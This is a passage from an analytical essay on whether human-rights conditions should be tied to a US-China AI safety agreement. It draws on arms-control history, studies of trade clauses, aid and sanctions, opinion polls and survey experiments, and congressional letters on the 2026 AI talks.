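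The best evidence for the first worry is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A free press would have made the programme much harder to hide.

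Missiles were easier to check because American satellites could count silos and submarines without Moscow's help. In 1983 they found a large radar in Siberia that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The Soviet Union was still a one-party state in 1988, when American inspectors began living beside a missile factory at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty and checking what left it.

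Sakharov seems to have accepted much of this by 1987, when he urged Gorbachev to make the missile deal without waiting for other issues. He kept arguing for an open society but did not want arms cuts to depend on one.

A narrower form of his argument, that inspectors need some openness even if citizens do not get it, has held up better. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq and North Korea had run secret nuclear programmes while inspectors visited only declared sites. The Additional Protocol of 1997, drawn up in response, covers workshops, mines and research sites that hold no nuclear material, and lets inspectors take samples over a wide area. Authoritarian governments can evidently accept such inspections without allowing a free press. By the Arms Control Association's count, 144 states have ratified a version of the protocol, many of them undemocratic, and Iran applied it for several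 years without political reform.

An AI agreement would probably be harder to verify than a missile treaty. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what the computers inside are training. Inspectors might need to examine records and talk to engineers, who would need to be free to answer honestly without losing their jobs or going to prison. A clause protecting those engineers would be a kind of human-rights condition and, unlike a demand to free unrelated prisoners, would help the agreement work.

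China's government might well refuse it as interference. The US government might also find it hard to accept, since democracies also punish people who reveal security secrets. Israel imprisoned the technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he described its nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986.

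## Statistical studies of conditions and sanctions

Four trade disputes and eight security agreements are too few to separate the effect of a rights condition from other influences. Political scientists have therefore also compared a hundred or more countries over several decades to see whether governments that faced conditions or sanctions later treated people better than governments that did not. Nearly all of these studies measure repression, and very few examine whether a condition prevented or ended an agreement.

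### Binding clauses in trade agreements

The best-known result, from Hafner-Burton's *Trading Human Rights* (2005), is optimistic. She studied preferential trade agreements, which give members better market access than other countries get. She separated "hard" rights clauses, which let a partner withdraw benefits after violations, from "soft" ones, which only declare support for human rights. Her data cover about 176 countries from the 1970s to 2002. Based on Amnesty International's reports, each country has a yearly repression score from 1 to 5, where 5 means terror against the whole population.

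She then estimated how a country's score depended on its agreements, after allowing for its previous year's score, wealth, trade and level of democracy. Soft clauses and human-rights treaties made no detectable difference, but hard clauses made a modest one. If it belonged to a hard agreement, a government at level 4 was about six percentage points more likely to improve the following year and two points less likely to get worse. For a government at level 5, the chance of staying there fell from 47% to 40%. These are yearly effects, so they could add up to quite a lot over a decade.

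Her cases show how this might work. In 1995 the European Parliament asked for an investigation of forced child labour in Pakistan. The European Commission considered an import ban but only threatened one, and Pakistan passed a law against child labour but enforced it poorly. After military coups, Niger and the Comoros were threatened with the loss of trade benefits under an EU agreement, and substantial reforms followed. But she lists China and Russia among the failures because the side granting the benefits lacked the resolve to use them as leverage.

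The finding mostly concerns countries that have trade agreements with the EU. Only 12% of the countries in hard agreements had no such agreement, so the data provide little evidence about what a clause written by Congress would do. Her measure also treats all hard agreements alike, whether a country stands to lose its main export market or very little.

### Selection

A bigger worry is that governments choose which agreements to sign. In a hypothetical group of 200 governments, all equally repressive today, half are planning reforms. Within five years, 60% of these reformers will improve, compared with only 10% of the others. Eighty of the reformers but only 20 of the others sign an agreement with a rights clause, and the clause has no effect.

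| | Signed | Of these, improved | Did not sign | Of these, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning reforms | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Not planning reforms | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 |

Half of the signers improve, compared with a fifth of the non-signers, so a clause that has no effect appears to raise the chance of improvement by 30 percentage points. This apparent effect disappears when reformers are compared only with other reformers, because 60% of them improve whether they sign or not. Researchers can't observe a government's plans, but they can control for factors associated with those plans, such as democracy or income. Any differences in plans that these factors don't capture still bias the estimate.

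Hafner-Burton anticipated this objection and, in a separate analysis, found that repressive governments joined hard agreements almost as often as others did. This finding is only a partial answer, because the bias comes from governments that are about to improve, whatever their current record. She also found that poor, democratising countries were the most likely to join, and these countries could plausibly have improved without the agreements.

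Spilker and Böhmelt (2012), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, argued that selection explains the whole effect. A government that expects to go on torturing people has reason to refuse a clause that could reduce its trade, so hard clauses should mainly bind governments that don't need them. They collected data on 174 countries and 249 agreements from 1977 to 2009 and first reproduced Hafner-Burton's result. Then they paired each of 1,377 country-years under a hard agreement with a similar country-year without one. The effect was close to zero in the paired data.

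Their null result shows that Hafner-Burton's finding is fragile, but not that clauses do nothing. They matched countries only on trade, democracy and whether the country had ratified two human-rights treaties, and not on prior repression. Most of their models after matching also dropped Hafner-Burton's control for the previous year's score. The margins of error were wide, and in three of the four models the effect they had found before matching lies well within the margin of error of the matched estimate.

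### Leverage and timing

Perhaps clauses work only on governments that would lose a lot by ignoring them. Donno and Neureiter (2018), in *Can human rights conditionality reduce repression?*, found that rights clauses in the EU's agreements with developing countries were associated with less repression and more political freedom only where a country depended heavily on EU aid. Enforcement also had more effect in those countries. In the African, Caribbean and Pacific group, the EU acted mostly after coups and flawed elections, which are public and easy to date, and less often over other abuses. How legally binding the clause was did not explain the differences between countries.

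Selection could still explain the finding, since aid-dependent governments may differ in other ways. If the finding is right, conditions are less likely to work on China, which does not depend on Western aid to a comparable degree.

Jung also finds small effects in *Illiberal Human Rights Norms in Trade and the Effectiveness of Western Conditionalities*, a 2025 working paper covering 213 EU trading partners from 1991 to 2019. Jung compared each country that entered an EU agreement with a weighted mix of countries without one, chosen so that their rights scores had followed a similar path beforehand. This handles selection better than a simple comparison, but the estimate would still be biased if a government signed just as it changed course.

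Jung expected EU agreements to improve human rights less in countries whose other trade partners abuse them, because those partners offer markets without conditions. Where such ties were weak, rights scores rose by 0.16 after an EU agreement, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the increase was marginally significant. Where the ties were strong, the estimate was 0.12 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates are so close that they give the theory little support. When Jung counted only agreements with stricter, enforceable clauses, the effect disappeared in both groups.

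The working paper also covers failed talks, which most studies ignore. Among countries that had begun negotiating with the EU, those with stronger ties to rights-abusing partners were considerably more likely to end up without a deal. Disputes over human rights are a common reason for such failures, but Jung did not separate them from disputes over other issues, such as farm tariffs. The result is consistent with the idea that conditions prevent deals when the other side has alternatives, but it can't show how many deals would have been reached without the conditions.

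Jung used executions as a further test, because the EU presses its partners hard to stop them. Governments with strong illiberal ties seemed somewhat less likely to execute people during talks. Once they had an agreement, they were more likely to do so than similar governments without one. The restraint during talks is statistically weak once Jung allows for wealth and other differences, but it resembles Moscow's decision in 1973 to stop collecting its diploma tax while Congress was still deciding on tariffs.

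### What a legislature adds

Studies of sanctions seldom separate penalties that a legislature required from those an executive chose. The closest test of a legislature's influence concerns EU trade deals. The European Parliament had no formal power to block most of them until the Lisbon Treaty gave it a veto in December 2009. In *Linking Human Rights to EU Trade*, Jung graded the rights clauses in 134 agreements from 0 to 5 for strictness and examined which of the EU's 216 trading partners concluded agreements between 1990 and 2022.

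Clauses were stricter when fewer Europeans trusted the Commission, which negotiates the agreements. Jung's explanation is that the Parliament, as the EU's directly elected body, gains influence when the executive is unpopular and uses human rights to assert itself. After 2009, clauses also became stricter for partners that exported a lot of manufactured goods, which suggests that some members wanted to protect European manufacturers as well as human rights abroad. The partner's human-rights record had no detectable effect on how strict its clause was.

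If the EU writes strict clauses for good and bad governments alike, Spilker and Böhmelt's idea that negotiators save them for well-behaved partners looks doubtful, at least for the EU. Selection could still affect which countries sign at all. After 2009, countries with worse records were less likely to have an agreement, especially when trust in the Commission was low.

The evidence is limited because trust in the Commission is a single figure for the whole EU each year, which gives the study only about thirty separate readings, and because the Lisbon Treaty arrived during a financial crisis that changed trade politics in many other ways. Still, the finding is consistent with what Congress did in the 1970s and 1990s, when members used rights conditions partly to take foreign policy back from presidents they distrusted. Together, Jung's two papers also suggest that a legislature can obtain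 stricter wording without improving how anyone is treated.

### Aid

A condition on aid can work only if donors are prepared to cut the money. Nielsen (2013), in *Rewarding Human Rights?*, examined aid from 17 rich countries to 118 developing ones between 1981 and 2004. Donors punished abusers selectively. They tended to cut aid when the abusive government had no close political ties to them, when its abuses caused trouble for them or their allies, and when the news media reported the abuses widely. Military allies and governments that voted with the donor at the United Nations could commit much more abuse without losing aid.

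Nielsen also found that earlier researchers had missed many penalties because they looked only at total aid. Donors usually cut money for things like roads, industry and debt relief but keep paying for basic services for the poor, much as the Harkin amendment allows. He did not test whether the cuts changed anybody's behaviour. Heinrich, Kobayashi and Long (2018), in *Voters Get What They Want (When They Pay Attention)*, likewise found that donors go easier on abusers who can offer them something valuable. Cooperation that makes dangerous AI systems safer would be very valuable to them.

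Measuring how aid affects repression requires aid to change for reasons unrelated to the recipient. *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion* (Carnegie and Marinov 2017) uses changes that come from the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which member states hold in turn, in an order set in advance. When a country's former colonial ruler holds the presidency while the EU is making its budget, that country gets considerably more aid. Events in Senegal do not affect when France's turn comes, so the timing of the extra aid is close to random.

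Countries that received such windfalls improved on several measures of human rights and governance, and the gains faded after the extra money stopped. This is probably the cleanest design in the field, but the lottery changed only the amount of aid a country got, not its terms. EU aid came with expectations about human rights, which may be why it helped, but the design can't separate their effects from those of the money. The countries studied were also former colonies of EU members, most of them much poorer and weaker than their donors.

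American aid may work differently. Ahmed (2016) used divisions within the House of Representatives to predict changes in American aid to 150 countries, and concluded that the aid harmed political rights. His method assumes that those divisions affect foreign governments only through aid. This assumption is less plausible than the corresponding one about an EU rota, because a divided House may also change American trade or military policy.

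Withdrawing aid can also backfire. *Costly Signals?* found that repression tended to increase after sudden cuts in American support for democracy programmes in developing countries from 1982 to 2013. Donors may leave when they see a crackdown coming, which would produce the same pattern. As recently as March 2026, *Foreign Aid for Human Rights*, a study of 121 recipient countries from 2002 to 2021, described aid's influence on human rights as largely unknown.

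### Country-wide sanctions

The most negative findings concern sanctions on whole economies. In a 2008 study covering 1976 to 2001, Reed Wood found that governments became more repressive under sanctions. He argued that sanctions threaten a ruler's hold on power, and the ruler responds by protecting core supporters and suppressing dissent. In a 2009 study covering 1981 to 2000, Dursun Peksen likewise found more torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment under sanctions. Broad sanctions did more damage than partial ones, and even sanctions whose stated aim was to improve human rights did damage.

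Selection is a problem here too, but it biases the results in the opposite direction. Suppose the 100 reformers in the table are instead 100 governments facing uprisings, and that 60% of them will become more repressive whatever other states do, compared with 10% of the 100 calmer governments. If other states sanction 80 of the governments facing uprisings and only 20 of the calmer ones, repression will rise in half of the sanctioned countries and a fifth of the others, so the sanctions will look harmful even though they had no effect.

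Governments do not impose sanctions at random. According to *Are All Dictators Equal?* (2013), some of the world's most repressive governments have never faced Western sanctions over democracy and human rights, while more competitive autocracies have faced them repeatedly. In these more competitive autocracies, a stolen election or a crackdown on protest is most likely to make news, and repression may already be rising.

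Economists who revisited American sanctions in 2020 first modelled which countries Washington was likely to sanction, then estimated the effect on those countries. They found no general harm to basic, political or economic rights, and some improvement in women's rights. But this kind of model needs a factor that makes sanctions more likely and does not otherwise affect repression, and good candidates are rare.

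Broad sanctions have probably not improved human rights on average. It is still unclear whether they make them worse. The older studies probably exaggerate the harm, but Wood's mechanism is plausible, and a ruler who fears losing power is unlikely to respond to lost trade by freeing the opposition.

### Threats that never become sanctions

Hafner-Burton argued that a threat is often enough, because giving way early spares both sides the harm of the penalty. Daniel Drezner tested this in 2003 on sanctions over economic and regulatory disputes, and found that cases that ended at the threat stage produced larger concessions than those in which sanctions were imposed. A later dataset, TIES, records 1,412 threatened or imposed sanctions from 1945 to 2005. Most of its cases are about trade, though, and governments give way more easily on trade issues such as fishing quotas than on their treatment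 of opposition parties.

Imposing sanctions can be worthwhile even if threats succeed more often. Suppose a government threatens 100 others with sanctions and 40 give in. It sanctions the remaining 60, and 15 of those give in later. Threats have succeeded 40% of the time and sanctions 25%, but the sanctions were used only on governments that had already resisted the threat. If the government announced that it would never impose sanctions, it would lose the 15 and probably many of the 40.

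A bill may therefore have most of its effect before it passes, as Jackson's did. But in 1994 the United States renewed China's trade status even though China had not met the human-rights conditions, which presumably led other governments to take American deadlines less seriously.

### From repression to risk agreements

The studies agree on more than their abstracts suggest. Promises with no penalty attached rarely have a measurable effect. Where conditions seem to help, the gains are small and come mostly from governments that depend on the side making the demand. Donors and sanctioning states also enforce their rules unevenly and are more lenient with useful partners. The studies disagree mainly about trade clauses and whether sanctions increase repression, largely because they handle selection differently. Better data may narrow these disagreements, but no statistical adjustment can fully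 determine what a government already planned to do.

None of these studies measures how a rights condition affects an agreement to reduce risk. Nearly all of them measure how a government treats its own people, so a condition that freed ten prisoners but wrecked an arms treaty would count as a success. Jung's data on failed talks come closest, but they cover trade, where the EU can usually do without any particular deal.

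The missing data would be hard to collect. A proper test would need a list of safety negotiations, some with rights demands and some without, including those that failed or never started. Poast compiled similar data for alliances and still found only 12 negotiations with a trade offer. No major arms-control agreement with Moscow has had a legally binding rights condition, so no method can estimate the effect of such a condition from those agreements.

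The countries studied are also poor comparisons for China. Most of the evidence comes from aid recipients and smaller trading partners facing a much stronger power, whereas China can find other markets. Nielsen's results suggest that a partner whose cooperation the United States needs would be among the last to face a penalty.

Still, the small effects matter for the bargaining theory. If a rights condition would bring improvements worth only a tenth as much as a safety agreement, linking the two is worthwhile only if the other side is at least 91% likely to accept. To justify the condition at lower odds, its supporters would have to expect much larger gains from China than researchers have usually found in countries with far less power to refuse, or show that the agreement could not get through Congress without it.

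## Surveys and experiments on what voters want

Voters make a human-rights condition politically necessary only if many of them would reject a useful agreement that lacks one. Pollsters have hardly ever asked about this. They have often asked whether people approve of defending human rights, which requires no sacrifice, and less often whether people would accept a sacrifice for it, which shows more commitment. A voter can think that the United States should defend human rights in China, accept higher import prices to that end, and still want an AI safety agreement that leaves prisoners out.

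### Human rights as one goal among many

In a University of Maryland poll of 1,891 Americans in early 2024, two-thirds of respondents, including majorities of Republicans and Democrats, favoured making the defence of human rights a goal of foreign policy. Brookings' *Americans strongly support defending human rights globally* (2024) summarises the poll.

Support appears weaker when polls compare human rights with other goals. In Gallup's *Top U.S. Foreign Policy Priority* (2026), a February poll, 55% of Americans called promoting human rights abroad very important, up from 48% a year earlier. It ranked eighth of 11 goals, while 80% called stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction very important.

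The ranking is much the same when the question is stricter. In April 2024, only about a quarter of Americans said that human rights abroad should be a top priority, compared with 63% for preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to Pew Research Center's *What Are Americans' Top Foreign Policy Priorities?* (2024). Voters who see an AI safety agreement as a form of non-proliferation may put its purpose well ahead of human rights, but nobody has established that voters see it that way.

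The parties also differ on human rights in general. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans' Goals for US Foreign Policy* (2024), Democrats have become more likely over the past decade to call human rights abroad a very important goal, and Republicans have not. But Republicans who care little about human rights elsewhere often care about them in China.

### Accepting a cost

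Pew Research Center's *Pressing China on human rights* (2021) reports a February 2021 survey in which 2,596 American adults chose between promoting human rights in China "even if it harms economic relations" and strengthening economic relations even if that meant not addressing human rights. Seventy per cent chose human rights and 26% chose economic relations. Republicans (72%) and Democrats (69%) chose human rights at similar rates. Yet only 34% of Americans in the same survey called human rights abroad a top priority, ranking it 15th of 20 issues.

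People were similarly keen on punishing individuals. In 2021, 84% of Americans favoured sanctions on Chinese officials responsible for abuses, although only 41% called human rights a very important foreign-policy goal, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans and Human Rights in China* (2022). The gap isn't surprising, because sanctions on officials cost Americans almost nothing.

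The 70% figure is weaker evidence of support for rights conditions than it may seem. The question didn't specify how much economic relations would suffer, and respondents could take "promote human rights" to mean a speech as easily as a tariff. They were also weighing human rights against trade, not against their own safety.

Opinion may also have moved since 2021. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans had a favourable view of China in March 2026, nearly double the share in 2023. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reports that 76% thought the tariffs had been bad for the American cost of living. Only 34% favoured broad cuts in trade with China, down from 57% in 2021. Those tariffs had nothing to do with human rights,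 but the drop suggests that some people who accept a cost in principle change their minds once they have to pay it.

Europeans chose human rights over economic ties at least as readily as Americans did. *Negative Views of China Tied to Critical Views of Its Policies* (Silver, Huang and Clancy, 2022) reports answers to the same question from 19 countries, 11 of them European.

| Country | Promote human rights in China, even at economic cost | Strengthen economic ties, even without addressing human rights |
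|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 87% | 12% |
| United Kingdom | 83% | 14% |
| Germany | 78% | 20% |
| Netherlands | 78% | 20% |
| Spain | 75% | 20% |
| Greece | 73% | 24% |
| Italy | 72% | 23% |
| Belgium | 70% | 25% |
| United States | 68% | 28% |
| France | 65% | 30% |
| Poland | 56% | 24% |
| Hungary | 37% | 44% |

Opinion differs outside Europe and North America. In South Korea, a democracy where 80% of people had an unfavourable view of China, 62% still put economic ties first. These attitudes are only loosely related. The Dutch, for example, were the most likely of the 19 publics to call China's human-rights policies a very serious problem for their country (64%), yet 65% of them said their country's relations with China were good.

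Given these figures, members of the European Parliament are politically free to ask for a condition. But the figures don't show that voters would punish a member for approving an agreement without one.

### Support for agreements without a rights clause

Polls on actual or proposed deals give better evidence of whether voters would reject one that omits human rights. In spring 2026, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 72% of Americans, including at least 70% of each party's supporters, supported a deal in which the United States would lower tariffs on Chinese goods and China would buy more American farm products. The question described no other terms. In the same research, 58% called China a rival or an adversary. So a public that mostly distrusts China will support a deal with it that omits human rights, at least when the question doesn't mention them.

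Americans also expressed fairly broad support for more cooperation with China on issues affecting both countries in a June 2025 survey by the Committee of 100, a civic group, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026).

On AI, a University of Maryland survey found that 74% of respondents favoured working towards a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support was down from 81% in 2024 but was almost equal in the two parties. Respondents had first weighed arguments on both sides, including the objection that enemies might build such weapons anyway. The treaty would cover many countries, so supporting it does not imply trust in China.

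Voters seem willing to give up some advantage over China for safety too. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. That choice was about American regulation, and some of these voters might well object to an agreement with Beijing.

When Donald Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, 51% of registered voters said it was very important that he discuss human rights there, according to Napolitan News Service's *As Trump Visits China, Human Rights and War Are Top of Mind* (2026). No other topic scored higher, and Republicans and Democrats gave nearly identical answers. But a president can discuss human rights on a parallel track, without making them a condition of cooperation. The polls are all consistent with a public that wants its president to raise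 the subject and also to reach a deal.

### Experiments that name a price

A poll can show that most people support two goals without showing which one they would give up. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read slightly different descriptions of the same policy. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups' answers should come from the difference in wording.

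Tonya Putnam and Shapiro (2017), in *International Law and Voter Preferences*, tested support for punishing forced labour in Myanmar. They surveyed 2,724 American adults online in September 2007. Some read that the government paid its forced labourers and that abuse was not common. Others read that the workers were not paid and often suffered verbal and physical abuse. Putnam and Shapiro also varied what they told respondents about international law and the effect of sanctions on American interests.

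The severity of the abuse mattered most, raising support for government action by 0.57 points on a five-point scale, about half a standard deviation. Telling people that sanctions would hurt American strategic interests and the economy lowered support by 0.25 points compared with saying nothing about interests. Telling them that forced labour broke international law raised support by only 0.11 points, and mentioning a treaty that Myanmar had signed added nothing further.

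The average among people who expected harm to American interests was still 3.33, slightly above the middle of the scale. This is decent evidence that voters will accept some harm to those interests to punish abuses. But the researchers described the harm vaguely, and respondents heard no counterarguments. People with more interest in foreign policy also reacted more strongly to the warning about American interests, and they may be the most likely to follow a debate on an AI agreement.

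The experiment by Heinrich and colleagues is closer to a safety agreement, because the abusive government has something to offer. In September 2015 they recruited 1,414 Americans through an online marketplace for small tasks and analysed 1,386 responses. All participants read that the United States planned to give between $25 million and $75 million to a regime that "widely imprisons and tortures members of an ethnic and religious minority". A third read only this, while the others also read that officials said the aid secured cooperation vital to either American security interests or American economic interests.

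People may be embarrassed to admit that they would fund torturers, so the researchers had each person secretly flip a coin. Those who got tails answered the question about aid, and those who got heads used the same four buttons to report the quarter of the year in which they were born. Nobody could tell which question a given person had answered, but the researchers knew roughly how birthdays are distributed, so they could subtract the expected birthday answers from the total.

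When no benefit was stated, an estimated 70% strongly opposed the aid and another 19% mildly opposed it. When officials cited security, strong opposition fell to 46%, and mild support rose from 9% to 20%. The economic justification had a similar effect. The amount of money made almost no difference.

This result supports both sides of the argument about rights conditions. A security benefit moved about a quarter of the public out of strong opposition. But nearly half remained strongly opposed even after officials told them the cooperation was vital, which is the best available sign that some voters would reject a useful deal with an abusive government. An earlier experiment on aid to Chad found little willingness to accept such a deal. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that participants in that experiment may have given the socially acceptable answer or reacted to Chad in particular. Voters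 would certainly have particular reactions to China too.

Aid is also harder for voters to accept than a safety agreement, because it gives American money to governments that torture, and taxpayers may feel complicit. Heinrich and Kobayashi's *How do people evaluate foreign aid to "nasty" regimes?* likewise found a strong aversion to such aid. An AI incident channel pays the other government nothing, so opposition to it would probably be lower. Every version of the 2015 experiment described unconditional aid, so it can't show whether a rights condition would have won over the opponents.

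Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks reported in 2020 that Americans and Britons were more willing to attack a country that violated human rights than one that respected them. Two other American experiments found the same difference and no sign that it depended on whether the country was an ally. This may be because abuses make a government look more dangerous. If so, voters might doubt an AI agreement with China because they expect China to cheat, and stricter inspections might reassure them more than a release of prisoners would.

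The reputation of the president who signs the agreement probably matters too. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) ran survey experiments on the saying that only Nixon could go to China. They found that hawkish leaders are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation with an enemy. A rights condition might therefore be more useful as political protection for a president whom voters consider soft on China. However, Mattes and Weeks (2022) argued in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* that conciliatory gestures by hawks may be received worse abroad, which could offset the advantage at home.

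### The missing AI experiment

No known survey has shown some people an AI agreement with China that includes a rights clause and others the same agreement without one. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans about global AI development, but the topics it lists are the importance of American leadership, whether the United States or China is ahead, and inequality between countries.

The experiment would not be hard to run. Everyone would read that the United States and China had agreed to report serious AI accidents to each other and to test their most dangerous models before release. The researchers would vary three features at random:

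| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Human rights | No mention; the president will raise political prisoners in separate talks; the agreement takes effect only after China frees 50 named prisoners |
| Verification | Each government reports on itself; foreign inspectors may visit data centres and question engineers |
| Expected benefit | Experts expect a slightly lower risk of an AI disaster; experts expect half the risk |

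That makes 12 versions of one agreement. Respondents would say whether they supported the version they read and whether they would want their senator to vote against it.

Varying the verification would help separate moral objections from distrust. If inspections raised support as much as freeing the prisoners did, many people who ask for a rights clause may mainly want assurance that China will keep its word. Varying the benefit would show whether people relax their demands when the danger is greater, as the aid experiment suggests they would.

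Suppose 60% of respondents supported an agreement that did not mention human rights and 68% supported a version that required the release of prisoners. A majority would then have accepted the agreement without the condition, even though advocates would call the result a mandate for it. The eight-point gap is also a net figure, so it could conceal opposition from people who think the condition will prevent a deal.

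A second question would measure rejection directly. The researchers would tell people who had read the strict version that China had refused to free the prisoners, then ask whether the United States should sign anyway. Some would probably say no even though they would have accepted an agreement that never mentioned prisoners, because dropping a public demand looks like surrender. The difference in support between this group and the group that read the version without a rights clause would estimate how much support an agreement loses when a government makes a demand and then withdraws it, as Bill Clinton did in 1994 over tariffs on Chinese goods.

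With support near 50%, researchers would need about 3,100 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need about four times as many, or 12,500, to detect a five-point difference in the clause's effect between the high-benefit and low-benefit versions. With a smaller sample, they could learn whether the clause is popular, but probably not whether people give it up when the benefits of cooperation are higher.

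### How a minority can impose a condition

Congress can write a condition without public demand for it. It passed bills to sanction Burma in 1990, 1993, 1995–1996, 1997, 2003 and 2007. In July 2007, Putnam and Shapiro ran a preliminary survey of 297 Americans and found that respondents, including those who described themselves as politically engaged, knew little about the country. A few committed legislators and campaigners must have been mainly responsible for these bills.

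The Soviet case looks similar. In a Cold War poll that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs cites, 47% of Americans thought Soviet mistreatment of Jews and other minorities was a matter of American concern. Fewer took the opposite view, but a far larger share of senators backed Henry Jackson's amendment after the Soviet Jewry movement had organised for it.

A hypothetical example shows why a senator might side with a minority. In a state with a million voters, 700,000 would accept an AI agreement without a rights clause and 300,000 would not. Only 10,000 of the 700,000 would remember the issue on election day and vote against a senator for blocking the agreement. Of the 300,000, 50,000 belong to diaspora groups, churches or human-rights organisations and would vote against a senator for letting it through without the clause. Insisting on the clause therefore gains the senator a net 40,000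 votes.

Broad public approval of human-rights clauses helps the organised minority that campaigns for them. A senator who opposes a clause has to explain why to people who have heard only that it would free prisoners, and 70% of Americans have told pollsters that they would give something up for human rights in China. The senator may find it easier to vote for the clause and hope that the president waives it.

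Organised opponents can change this calculation, as exporters and farmers did over China's tariffs. An AI incident channel would have no comparable group of customers, and although AI companies might defend it, they would lose less from its failure than a farmer loses from a closed market. A rights condition could therefore be easier to pass on a safety agreement than on trade, even though the bargaining theory suggests it would do more damage to a safety agreement.

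### What weak attention does to the polls

Most voters would first form an opinion on an AI agreement when a pollster asked about it. In an April 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 83% of Americans said it was more important for the president to focus on domestic policy, while 14% chose foreign policy. Opinions formed during a poll can change quickly once a real agreement is in the news and both sides are advertising.

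Party leaders would influence how voters' opinions change. Guisinger (2021), in *Trade Policy is Back in the News*, describes research with Elizabeth Saunders on several foreign-policy issues, which found that when the public is unsure and the parties have not taken sides, people accept information from a wide range of sources, partisan or not. Scientists who warned about AI accidents, or former prisoners who described Chinese jails, might then influence opinion. Once the parties fought over the agreement, people would probably listen mostly to their own side, and the near-identical Republican and Democratic answers in today's polls would be of little use for predicting their views.

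Heinrich and colleagues also studied when voters' preferences affect policy. Using American aid records and counts of how often the *New York Times* covered each country's leader, they found that the government treated useful human-rights abusers more leniently only when coverage was heavy.

If AI agreements work the same way, publicity might help a deal without a rights clause, provided voters believe the deal makes them safer. A technical arrangement that hardly anyone has heard of would be more vulnerable to a determined committee chair. But senators do not have to defend an aid budget in a televised treaty debate, and no one has tested how voters would weigh a lower risk of an AI disaster against evidence of torture when both are on the news every night.

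## What legislators have asked of AI talks with China

No known poll has tested a rights clause in an AI agreement, but members of Congress had several chances to ask for one in 2026. The United States and China agreed in May to hold AI talks, and over the next six months members wrote letters, held hearings and promoted bills that touched on the talks. Their requests are evidence of what legislators want when talks are no longer hypothetical, although a letter to the president commits its signers to very little.

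### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Official talks on AI risks began under Joe Biden, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump discussed AI with Xi at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Senate Foreign Relations Democrats said in a statement that the two governments would discuss how to keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors. They welcomed the news and asked for a briefing on what the talks would cover.

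Xi visited Washington in September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The White House called the November meeting the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

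Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told a television interviewer the next day that the two leaders had agreed a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Xinhua's Russian-language account, Xi spoke more generally of preventing AI risks and keeping AI under human control.

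As the two governments described them, these steps were talks, a channel and an understanding between leaders, all of which a president can agree to without a vote in Congress. Members who wanted a rights condition had no treaty or trade bill to attach it to, so they would have had to ask for it in a letter or write it into some other law.

### What the letters asked for

On 18 September, six days before the Washington summit, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, led the letter with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four aims:

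- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
- a standing crisis channel, for coordinating in an emergency and reporting anomalous events
- action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers

Human rights do not appear among the aims or in the passages the committee published. The signers conceded that "there is much we disagree on", but argued that the two countries are vulnerable to the same AI risks and that talks should be "focused and practical". This comes close to arguing for leaving other disputes out.

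Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, went further in a 23 September letter to Trump, asking for a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use frontier models, with technological means of checking that both sides comply (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development and cited American arms agreements with the Soviet Union as a precedent (IANS, an Indian news agency, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026). The publicly quoted passages of the letter contain no human-rights demand either.

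A verified pause would be a much bigger commitment than a hotline, and a president might well have to bring it to Congress. So these senators were already thinking about the kind of agreement they might vote on, and they stressed verification as the safeguard.

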